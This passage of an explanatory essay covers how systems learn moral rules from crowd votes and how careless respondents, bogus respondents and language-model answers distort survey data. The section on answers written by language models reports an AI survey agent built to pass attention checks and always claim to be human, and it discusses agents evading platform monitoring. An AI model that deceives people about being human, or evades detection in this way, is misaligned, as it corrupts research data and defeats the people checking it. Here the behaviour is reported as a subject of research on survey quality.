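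The third careless voter looks at the characters only to count them, and saves the larger group. Each session of the Moral Machine has two dilemmas for each of six contrasts (humans or pets, high or low status, women or men, young or old, fit or large, more or fewer characters) and one completely random dilemma. The groups are equal in size for the first five contrasts, so counting heads settles only two or three of the 13 dilemmas. If these voters flip a coin for the rest, those answers cancel out across voters, but their answers about group size all push the mean in the same direction.

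Suppose attentive voters give each life a weight of 1 and each child an extra 1.5. They score one child at 2.5 and two adults at 2, so they would save the child. Head-counters give each life a weight of 3 and children nothing extra. If 30% of voters are head-counters, the mean weight of a life is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 and the mean bonus for a child is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. With these means, the child scores 2.65 and the two adults score 3.2, so the car saves the adults.

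Some voters who only count heads believe on reflection that only numbers should matter, so their answers are not errors by their own standard. The system fits the same weights to their answers as to those of voters who would have considered age if they had looked longer.

### How large a voter's weights become

This example assumed that head-counters have a weight of 3. With that weight, the car starts saving the two adults once head-counters exceed about 14% of voters, but if the weight were 1 per life, they would have to exceed a third. Another short derivation from the formulas shows that the data often cannot determine which weight is right.

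Suppose a head-counter answers three dilemmas in which one group is larger by one person, and saves the larger group each time. If the weight per life is 1, the probability of all three answers is 0.84³, or about 60%. The probability rises to 93% if the weight is 2, and to 99.6% if it is 3. A larger weight always makes these answers more probable, so no finite weight fits best.

The same happens with 14 comparisons and 23 features. One feature is the sum of 20 others, so 22 of the weights can vary independently. Each click adds the condition that the chosen outcome should score higher than the rejected one. Unless some of the comparisons largely duplicate one another, 22 free weights can satisfy all 14 conditions, whichever pictures the voter clicked on. Doubling all the weights then makes every click more probable, and so does doubling them again, so there is no finite best fit. This is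 usually true even of voters who flip coins, because their 14 answers rarely contradict one another enough to rule out weights that fit them all.

A computer program still has to return a number, so it may stop after a set number of steps or when further improvement becomes tiny, or its designers may build in a penalty for large weights. The paper describes plain maximum likelihood and mentions no penalty, so the sizes of many voters' weights probably depend as much on where the program stopped as on how strongly the voters felt.

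These sizes would not matter if each voter had one vote, but the system averages the voters' weights, so a voter with larger weights has more influence. Suppose three voters have weights of 1, 1 and −3 on some feature. Two of them want more of it, but the mean is −⅓, so the system chooses the outcome with less. A vote among the three models would favour the outcome with more. If the outcomes differ by one unit, the first two voters each choose the higher one 84% of the time and the third almost never does, so the higher outcome gets 56% of the votes. A minority with strong preferences may sometimes deserve to win, but in this system a large weight can also come from a simple rule applied without exception, or from an arbitrary choice in the fitting program.

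### Tests on simulated and real voters

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. In the main experiment they created 20 voters and gave each ten weights that varied around a common mean. The voters compared pairs of random options, with Gaussian noise added to every score, and the system learned each voter's weights from these comparisons. The researchers then checked, on 100 test cases with five options each, whether a Borda count using the learned weights picked the same winner as one using the true weights. They averaged the results over 50 runs and also varied the settings one at a time.

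| Simulated setting | Accuracy with 30 comparisons per voter | Accuracy with 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Doubling the number of voters cut the error rate with 30 comparisons from 15.7% to 10.7%, as expected if independent errors cancel out. The setting with 20 features, the closest to the Moral Machine's 23, gave the lowest accuracy even though each simulated voter answered at least twice as many questions as the average visitor. The designers say that 14 comparisons may be too few to learn truly accurate models of individual voters. A crowd of 1.3 million should make up for much of this, provided the errors are independent.

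The simulated voters' errors are independent because the program drew fresh noise for every voter and every option. None of these voters clicked without reading, decided by counting people, or misunderstood the question in the same way as the others. The test therefore confirms that the system copes with random error, but it cannot show how the system copes with errors that voters share.

In a second experiment, the designers tested the averaging step. They gave the system the voters' true weights and compared the winner under the mean weights with the winner of a vote. Agreement rose with the number of voters, reaching 93.9%. Averaging can therefore change the result in about one case in sixteen, even when the system has every voter's true weights.

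The designers could not repeat the learning test on real visitors, but they could repeat the averaging test. They estimated the result of a vote among the 1.3 million fitted models by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing a ranking from that voter's model. Over 3,000 cases, this test produced the 98.2% agreement for two options. With ten options, agreement was 95.1%. Cases like the one with weights of 1, 1 and −3, in which the mean gives a different result from the majority of fitted voters, must therefore be rare in the Moral Machine data.

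Careless answers can still distort both sides of this comparison, as in the example with the child and the two adults. Attentive voters alone would choose the child 69% of the time. If 30% of voters are head-counters, who almost never choose the child, the child's share in a vote among the fitted models falls to 0.7 × 0.69 = 48%. The vote and the summary model then both pick the two adults, so the test would count this case as a success.

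### Pooling voters

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tested the learning step on real people by trying to predict clicks held back from the model. They assumed that each person's weights come from a common distribution with its own mean and spread, which they call the group's norms. Data from one respondent therefore help the model estimate the others' weights. The common distribution also keeps the weights from growing without limit, because it makes extreme values improbable.

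Kim and colleagues drew samples of between 4 and 128 people from 10,000 visitors who had completed a session. They trained their pooled model on each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. They compared it with two models that gave everyone the same weights and one that fitted each person separately, as the voting system does. The separate model did not improve as the sample grew, because it fitted each voter using only that voter's answers. The pooled model improved steadily. It also predicted better than the two models that gave everyone the same weights, which suggests that visitors differ in their values.

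Noothigattu and colleagues cite this result as a remedy for the shortage of comparisons, and it works well for random error. If a person's 13 answers contain a few slips, pooling them with the rest of the group's answers moves the estimate back towards ordinary values. But pooling also moves everyone's estimate towards any error in the group's mean. If many visitors simply count heads, the model will learn that people in this group care a lot about numbers, and it will raise its estimate for a hurried visitor whose answers give little evidence either way. Predictive accuracy doesn't expose this problem, because a head-counter's next choice between unequal groups is easy to predict and a model that has learned a common shortcut therefore scores well.

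The study also contains some evidence that visitors were not just clicking at random. Kim and colleagues compared response times with the model's predictions for 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American respondents. People took longer to answer when the model's predicted probability was closer to 50%. Random clicking would not produce this pattern, but shortcuts might, because people could answer quickly when a shortcut applied and would need longer when it didn't. The pattern therefore does not show that respondents weighed everything in the picture.

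Later users of the data have mostly stopped modelling individuals. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), a study of voting rules that share out decisions fairly, says that models based on 13 comparisons per person have low accuracy, and instead fits one model to each of 197 countries. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats each country as a single voter, and excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios or with a model that fits less than half of its own training data. With thousands of answers per country, random answers largely cancel out before the fitting begins, and the weights have a finite best fit. But a shortcut that is common in a country remains in that country's weights, and one that is common everywhere also remains in the final result.

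### What averaging does to a minority

Careful voters may be a minority, so it matters how much influence averaging leaves to people who disagree with most of the crowd. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed this mathematically for the averaging method of the 2018 system. They modelled a population of two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same views, and asked how often the system's decision matches the minority's preference when the groups disagree.

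They treat each group's weights as an arrow. Only an arrow's direction affects which outcome scores higher, and the chance that two arrows give opposite rankings for a randomly chosen pair of outcomes is proportional to the angle between them. That chance is one half for arrows at right angles and one for opposite arrows. The mean arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. The share of disputed cases decided the minority's way is the angle between the mean and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

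The table applies this formula to a minority of 30%, assuming, as Feffer and colleagues do, that all the arrows have the same length.

| Share of cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those cases that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| One half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

The minority's influence is always smaller than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups move further apart. A careful minority would therefore have least influence when the rest of the crowd is most badly wrong. Averaging still gives minorities more influence than a separate majority vote on every case, which would give this one none. Feffer and colleagues found that taking the median of each weight has the same result as majority voting in their setting. Picking one person at random and following that person's weights would give each group influence proportional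 to its size, but a random draw would then decide life-and-death policy.

Treating the arrows as equal in length is a simplification. In the 2018 system their lengths depend on the fitting, so a minority with very large weights can have more influence than its size justifies, as the voter with −3 did. But experiments with real data support the theory. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, a single model trained on equal samples from every country made the same choice as a vote for the most popular option in 84% of rounds, on dilemmas selected for high disagreement. The model leaned towards the majority rather than blending everyone's views in proportion.

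Feffer and colleagues also considered voters who misreport their views to gain influence. The majority can always cancel out the minority's influence by exaggerating in the right direction, and it wins every dispute in every stable outcome (where neither group could gain by changing its report). Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to misreport, because they were taking part in a study of people's opinions and their answers would not control any car. They would have more reason to do so if they knew that their answers would set the rules for real cars.

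### When only the ranking matters

The harm from errors in the weights also depends on what a system uses the weights for. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used crowd-sourced judgements only to break ties. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Several sets often tie for the largest number.

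The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which characteristics ought to matter, and kept the three most popular: age, behaviour affecting health, and general health. They then paid 289 other respondents a dollar each to compare imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This made eight profiles, and every respondent judged all 28 pairs. The researchers combined the 8,092 answers into one score per profile, using a model in which the probability of choosing patient i over patient j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two patients' scores.

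Random clicking can't have been very common among these respondents, who chose the young, healthy light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons that included this patient. Someone clicking at random would do so only half the time, so random clicks could account for at most 12% of the answers in these comparisons, even if everyone else always chose this patient. Always clicking on the upper patient would not have favoured anyone overall either, because the researchers reversed the order on the screen for half of the sample.

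Freedman and colleagues then simulated five years of a kidney exchange 20 times. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients, whatever their profile. When the crowd's scores were used to break ties, young, healthy light drinkers were matched nearly twice as often as old, heavy drinkers with cancer. Most of the difference occurred among patients with hard-to-match blood-type combinations, while the others did about equally well under both algorithms.

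The scores ran from 1 for the most popular profile to 0.003 for the least popular. Noothigattu and colleagues had objected that such numbers do not measure how much a patient matters, because preferring a young patient to an old one 90% of the time doesn't imply that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference by replacing the scores with numbers between 1 and 0.993 that kept the profiles in the same order. The simulated exchange matched almost the same proportions of each profile as before, and other scores that preserved the ranking gave similar results.

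This makes the kidney system much less sensitive to random error than the Moral Machine's. Coin flips leave the order of the profiles intact, and only the order matters much. The Moral Machine's system has to decide between one child and two adults, so it adds up weights across people, and the sizes of the weights can change the result. The objection that Noothigattu and colleagues raised against the kidney scores therefore applies more strongly to their own system, where a large weight may reflect only the voter's consistency.

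Other errors could change the ranking. The respondents chose a 70-year-old light drinker without cancer in 56.1% of that patient's comparisons, and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 43.5%. Few of them probably knew the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. If most overestimated the danger, they may have ranked the younger patient too low. Freedman and colleagues recommend that whoever sets the priorities in a real exchange be able to get expert advice on this point.

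## Studies of online samples: how many respondents are inattentive, and which way they err

The respondents in the kidney study agreed so strongly about the young, healthy light drinker that few of them could have been clicking at random. Most moral questions have no answer that nearly everyone gives, so researchers need other ways to find inattentive respondents. Pollsters and psychologists have developed several, mainly for surveys on politics, health and personality. Their results also give some idea of whether inattentive people err at random or in one direction.

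### How researchers detect inattention

One way to detect inattentive respondents is the attention check, a question whose correct answer is obvious or prescribed, such as an instruction to tick "disagree". How many people fail depends heavily on the check. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* compared four survey platforms and found that respondents passed two absurd questions much more often than a check hidden in a set of instructions. A respondent can also pass checks by watching for them, yet skim everything else.

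Another method is to ask about things that cannot be true. For the Pew Research Center study *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 American adults whether they used a social media site that does not exist, received payments from an agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. Of these respondents, 18% said yes at least once, although no more than 10% said yes to any single question. The method does not detect respondents who answer no to everything.

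Mercer reports that checking for people who finish too quickly, or who always choose the same answer, misses most bogus respondents (people who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only the reward). Speed is even less useful as a clue when respondents get help from a language model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that people they suspected of using one were no faster than the others.

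Researchers can also ask the same question twice in different words, as in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, and check whether each person's answers match. But a respondent who always clicks the same point on the scale will give matching answers without reading anything.

These methods can give very different figures for the same people, so any estimate of the share of inattentive respondents depends on the test used. Mercer also applied a commercial screening system, which checks for signs such as irrelevant written answers, a tendency to answer yes and duplicate internet addresses. It flagged 48% of the sample, while the impossible questions flagged 18%.

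### Failure rates by platform

In the most recent comparison, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for answers from AI agents, programs that can fill in a whole survey by themselves. They tried 12 tests on 211 people they surveyed in person, kept five that almost none of these people failed, and then gave the survey to about 900 respondents on seven online platforms.

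The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five tests. The last column is calculated from these rates for the worst case on a two-option question, where everyone who failed chooses the less popular option. It gives the majority that the other respondents would need to outvote them.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test | Majority needed among the rest |
|---|---|---|
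| In person | 2.4% | 51% |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 53% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 55% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 56% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 57% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 58% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 62% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% | 85% |

People who looked up answers or pasted in text could also fail the tests, so not everyone who failed was a machine. People who clicked at a human pace without reading could pass, so the tests do not measure ordinary inattention. But the differences between platforms are large. On Prolific, unreliable respondents could reverse only a close result, while on Mechanical Turk they could in principle reverse a four-to-one majority.

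Older comparisons give a similar ranking. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection*, Prolific's respondents passed an average of 2.79 out of three attention checks and Mechanical Turk's passed 2.28. According to an online summary of *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect were in the top group for careful answering and unscreened Mechanical Turk was in the bottom group. Earlier estimates of the share of unreliable respondents were often lower. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reported that in 2020 the Pew Research Center put bogus respondents at 4 to 7% of opt-in samples, which are made up of people who sign up themselves. Pew's check for made-up websites caught only about 2%.

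Mechanical Turk has a poor record partly because its main safeguard is a worker's approval rating. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that universities expect researchers to pay everyone who completes a study, so careless workers keep good ratings. Some people who give the worst answers may not understand the questions. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how the researcher Litman traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but this does not improve the data that researchers had already collected there.

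### Which way careless respondents lean

Most of the evidence suggests that careless respondents do not answer at random. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* notes that people cannot produce truly random sequences even when they try, and several studies have found that careless answers favour particular options. If careless answers were random, their number would matter little to the voting system. Researchers earlier made this assumption about online data. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* recalls that they excused bad data as noise that "can be compensated for through larger samples", and the Moral Machine's designers gave a very similar reply.

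The best-documented habit is saying yes. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. In an earlier Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents did something similar, compared with only 1 to 2% of people whom pollsters had recruited at random. Bogus respondents also tend to approve of whatever they are asked about. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) found that 78% of them approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, the health care law he had tried to repeal.

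Careless respondents also favour options that come first. Mercer showed the answers to 13 questions in one order to half of the sample and in the reverse order to the other half. On average, an answer gained 7 percentage points from coming first. For example, 43% said that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that answer was at the top, and 34% when it was at the bottom. With slider scales, *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection* estimated that 8% of respondents were careless and that they tended to choose the left side. The fitted curve puts their average answer about 35% of the way along the scale from the left.

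The Moral Machine's design protects it fairly well from both habits. Its pairwise comparisons have no "yes" to click, and placing the pictures at random cancels out any preference for the first one. Datasets that ask whether an act is acceptable are more exposed, because a habit of agreeing makes every act look more acceptable.

Randomizing the order of the answers did not remove another bias in Mercer's data. He asked people how they had voted in the 2024 presidential election and varied the order of the candidates. Those who had said yes to at least 10 questions reported voting for Trump over Harris by a margin of 30 points, whichever name came first. Mercer suggests that many of these respondents simply name the winner. Respondents of the same kind in an earlier study claimed to have voted for Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points, so a preference for Republicans probably does not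 explain the result. Someone who wants to finish a moral dilemma without thinking might similarly choose whichever outcome sounds more respectable, and swapping the pictures would not remove that bias.

*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes another kind of careless respondent, who forms an expectation from the instructions or the first few questions and answers according to it. A Moral Machine visitor who sees two dilemmas about children and old people might decide that the site is about age and look only for children from then on.

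Even people who answer at random can err in the same direction. Suppose 1% of people would approve of an act if they thought about it, and 10% of respondents flip a coin. The survey will then show about 6% approval. Almost all of the coin-flippers would have condemned the act if they had thought about it, so almost all of their errors are towards approval. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* found this pattern in a survey about cleaning during the pandemic. Problematic respondents were two to three times as likely as others to report using cleaning products on their skin, but eight to 29 times as likely to report gargling or drinking bleach solution. Such errors would hardly ever change which answer wins a vote, but they matter for datasets that record how many people hold an unusual moral view.

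Careless answers can also make unrelated things appear correlated. *New principles and new paths* reports that Zorowitz and colleagues found this in mental health research. Someone who answers at random will score too high on a symptom questionnaire, because most people have few symptoms of anxiety or depression, and too low on a reasoning task. If a sample includes enough careless respondents, people with more symptoms will seem to reason worse. The apparent link shrank each time the researchers added another quality check.

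The same mechanism can attribute moral views to the wrong people. An opt-in poll seemed to show widespread Holocaust denial among young Americans, but Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* explains that a Pew panel recruited by random sampling contained very few young people who denied the Holocaust. Many bogus respondents in opt-in samples claim to be young. In one such sample, 12% of the supposed young people told Pew they were qualified to operate a nuclear submarine. A system that learned each age group's values from such data would attribute opinions to young people that they don't hold.

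### Careless answers to a moral question

Zhang and colleagues ended their survey by asking respondents to rate how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who had failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who had passed gave 1.04. So many Mechanical Turk respondents had failed that they raised the overall average there to 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the people interviewed in person. Once the researchers removed the respondents who had failed, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which did not differ significantly from the in-person figure.

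A shared lean of this size would be a serious problem in a moral dataset, but this question is unusual because people who let AI answer their surveys may sincerely think that doing so is acceptable. Their ratings could therefore reflect a real opinion as well as carelessness. They would have no personal stake in whether a car should spare a child or two adults, so the lean on that question could be smaller or go in either direction.

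### Visitors to the Moral Machine

Visitors to the Moral Machine were unpaid, so they lacked the main motive of bogus respondents, which is to earn money by rushing through hundreds of sessions or lying about themselves to qualify. Most also answered before 2018, years before chatbots were in common use, so language models cannot have written those answers.

However, they had no obligation to answer carefully either. They could leave the game-like site at any moment, and some may have clicked quickly to reach the summary at the end, or played again and saved every cat to see what result they would get. Unpaid volunteers may well be more interested in the questions than paid workers, but also more willing to treat them as a joke, so we can't use rates from paid panels to estimate how many visitors were inattentive.

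Nearly half a million visitors completed an optional questionnaire from Awad and colleagues about their age, sex, education, income and beliefs. Most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American respondents to match the US population in age, sex, income and education, nearly all of the effects kept their direction. Differences between countries also followed known cultural and economic patterns. Random clicking could not have produced these patterns, so many visitors must have been responding to the characters.

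Reweighting deals with only part of the problem. It gives more weight to elderly women's responses because few elderly women took part, but it assumes that people who visit a website about driverless cars would make the same choices as people who don't. It also gives those responses more weight whether or not the women looked at the pictures. Reweighting had no effect on the voting system, in which young educated men count in proportion to their numbers on the site.

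### Answers written by language models

Researchers who collect moral judgements from paid respondents today also have to consider whether a person wrote them. Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what respondents copied, pasted and typed. In groups of about 50 people each, they suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model for their written answers. Other estimates for Prolific are higher. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This is an upper limit on AI use because people also copy text for other reasons.

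These studies mostly concern written answers, but a pairwise comparison takes only a click. Respondents who use a model for writing may still make the comparisons themselves, and make them badly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the text, compared with 91% of the others, although the leading chatbots all got it right. The suspected users also gave significantly different answers to six of nine opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms.

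AI agents can also complete surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and always claimed to be human when asked. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Fake respondents would just as easily change the majority answer to moral dilemmas that divide people almost evenly.

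Whether such agents are common is a separate question. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood failed to distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that a person sends to a survey, and agents that operate unaided within a survey company's panel. They say he never tested whether an agent could build up a credible account history and evade a platform's monitoring. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. Prolific funded a study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were probably not human, compared with 16% from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that nobody outside Prolific could check its detection tool.

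Zhang and colleagues' results fall between these positions. Their in-person comparison group makes the low rate on Prolific more credible, because it shows how often real people fail the same tests. But the tests never caught an agent whose designer knew them. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, while a human was paid $1, so the expense kept such agents away, and it will do so only as long as they cost more than they earn.

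### Why one model's answers share errors

Respondents who ask the same chatbot are more likely to make the same mistakes than careless respondents, whose mistakes have many different causes, even if some are common. The chatbot's answers all come from the same trained network, so if it misjudges a dilemma, it will tend to misjudge it for everyone who asks. These respondents' errors will then be highly correlated, which makes an average of their answers less precise. At a correlation of 0.9, the average of 100 respondents' answers is about as precise as the average of 1.1 independent ones.

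The similarity is easy to see in answers to harmless questions. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 respondents they suspected of using AI, 16 named a scientist or technologist, six of them Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 respondents. Giving a model different identities does not remove the tendencies its answers share. Westwood assigned his agent a new age, sex, education and party in each of 300 runs. It never agreed with two of the statements on a scale that measures a wish for chaos, probably because the model's developers had trained it not to endorse antisocial views.

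The clearest evidence on moral judgement comes from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). The researchers took 30 short scenarios that earlier work had used to show that models match human moral ratings, and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. On Prolific, 374 people (after excluding 26 who failed an attention check) rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers also gave both versions to four language models.

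Each model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. Between the two versions, people's ratings changed by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. For example, people gave 2.6 to someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 to someone who campaigns to release rightfully convicted ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81.

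The spread of the ratings matters as much as the averages. People's ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, while the model's had a standard deviation of 0.07 across ten repetitions. If 30% of the ratings in a moral dataset came from this model, the average for this campaign would be 0.7 × (−1.35) + 0.3 × 3.81 = 0.2, so a campaign that people on the whole thought unethical would look slightly ethical. A designer who saw thirty near-identical ratings in every hundred might take them as a sign of agreement.

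All four models are now old, and current ones may track changes in meaning much better. But a model that understands a question better does not necessarily answer it as a person would. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large later study in which training models to be useful assistants also made them worse at imitating people, and increasingly so with each generation. The models' answers may then be more thoughtful than a hasty respondent's, but if the goal is to capture what the public thinks, they are still errors, all in the same direction.

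### What screening removes

Researchers can try to remove bad respondents before using the answers. In Mercer's survey this worked reasonably well for the simplest habits. Removing everyone who had claimed something impossible cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions from 7% to 1%, and the average advantage of being listed first from 7 points to 3. The commercial system did almost as well, but it removed nearly half of the sample.

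Preventing bad answers is harder. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 respondents on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29% of respondents now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. These people had apparently not wanted to answer the questions in the first place.

A badly chosen screen can make a sample worse. Mercer also tried keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a list of registered voters, as some political pollsters do. This removed 64% of the sample and raised the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7% to 12%. The screen excluded the roughly half of respondents who had declined to give their contact details, and they were among the most careful.

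Screening also removes some groups more than others. The impossible questions flagged respondents who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white respondents, and men 9 points more often than women. Mercer thinks this is largely because bogus respondents lie about who they are, in which case removing them makes the data on Hispanic people more accurate. But real inattention may be related to education, age or tiredness. Rettig and Blom (2024), who studied whether members of a randomly recruited panel read a text of varying length, concluded that removing inattentive respondents probably leaves a biased sample. They recommend shorter questions that people of different abilities will read. If designers of a moral dataset remove everyone who skims a long dilemma, the dataset may over-represent the values of people who like reading such texts.

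Accurate screening can even move a result further from the truth. Before screening, Trump and Harris each had 48% among Mercer's respondents, though Trump had won the election by about 2 points. Removing those who failed the impossible questions put Harris ahead by 3 points, and screening with the commercial system put her ahead by 6. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and the bogus respondents had hidden this by naming Trump, the winner.

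Choosing a platform involves a similar trade-off. According to the summary of *Representativeness and response validity*, the samples that best resembled the American population, in opinions as well as in age and sex, were among the less careful. About 70% of their respondents answered on a phone, compared with fewer than 10% elsewhere. Two short attention checks at the start raised an overall index of careful answering from 0.77 to 0.82 without making the samples noticeably less representative, and the least careful samples improved most.

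## Repeat-question experiments: how often people contradict themselves

Screening can remove people who didn't read the question, but those who did may still answer differently next week. Researchers can only find that out by asking again.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a study in which interviewers asked a panel of Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Suppose each person either has a fixed opinion or flips a coin. Half of the coin-flippers would switch sides by chance, so if 35% of the panel switched, about 70% were flipping coins.

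Converse used the third interview to test this explanation. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their second answers should have predicted their third answers better than their first answers did. In general, the first and second answers predicted the third equally well, as they would if some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. This model fit almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. He did not think badly written questions caused the inconsistency, because people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it.

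*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) used the same panel to reject the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argued that someone can have an attitude and still vary in how they express it. For example, a person who leans slightly towards foreign aid might say no on some days. On either account, random variation cancels out in a large sample. The remaining average reflects what most people lean towards if Converse's critics were right, but if Converse was right, it is the opinion of a minority, diluted by the non-attitudes of everyone else.

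### Reversed verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested how steady people's answers about killing are, using six sacrificial dilemmas in which someone can cause one person's death to save five others. On Prolific, 288 people rated whether the person should do it, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), with 4 meaning neither. They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed so that they would be less likely to remember their first answers.

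About half of the ratings changed. On average, 14% of respondents crossed the midpoint of the scale, reversing their judgement on whether the person should act. This figure ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so most were more than small slips around the midpoint. The reversals were also spread across many people, with 33% of respondents reversing on one dilemma, only about 5% on three or more, and 46% on none.

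When someone reverses, at most one of their two answers can be right. If every respondent has a right answer to each question, a reversal rate of 14% therefore means at least 7% of all the answers were wrong.

A reversal would be less worrying if the person had thought again and found a better reason. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people a third time, a week later, and kept 241 of them. People who change their minds for a reason should usually stick to the new view. Instead, respondents who had reversed once had about five times the odds of reversing again. Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind. Unusual dilemmas don't seem to be the cause, because Rehren (2020) found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about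 as unstable.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that people may contradict themselves because of passing influences such as mood, tiredness or the way a question is framed, though they didn't measure any of these. Moods differ from person to person, so errors due to mood would largely cancel out in a crowd.

### Kidney choices over ten sessions

In sacrificial dilemmas, people decide whether to act, but most systems that learn from crowds use pairwise comparisons. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies on Prolific that repeated such comparisons. Respondents had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and in each session they made 60 choices about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Six comparisons appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients'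 positions and shuffled the order of the facts to make the repeats harder to recognise. Many people dropped out, and the analysis included only those who answered at least half of the questions, who were 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second.

Some of the repeated comparisons were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, had an elderly dependant and would be able to work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain 10 years, had no dependants and would be unable to work. More than 99% of answers favoured the first patient. Average response stability on comparisons like this was at least 99%, so people hardly ever contradicted themselves.

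A harder comparison was between an underweight patient who would gain ten years and an obese one who would gain 20. The underweight patient had waited longer and had an elderly dependant, but could work only half as many hours. Respondents chose the underweight patient 52.9% of the time, and average response stability was 86.4%. Stability was 85.8% and 87.9% on the other two hard comparisons in the second study, and 89.7% on the only one in the first study that really divided people. Boerstler and colleagues put instability on controversial cases at about 10 to 18%. Only five of the 52 respondents in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six repeated comparisons.

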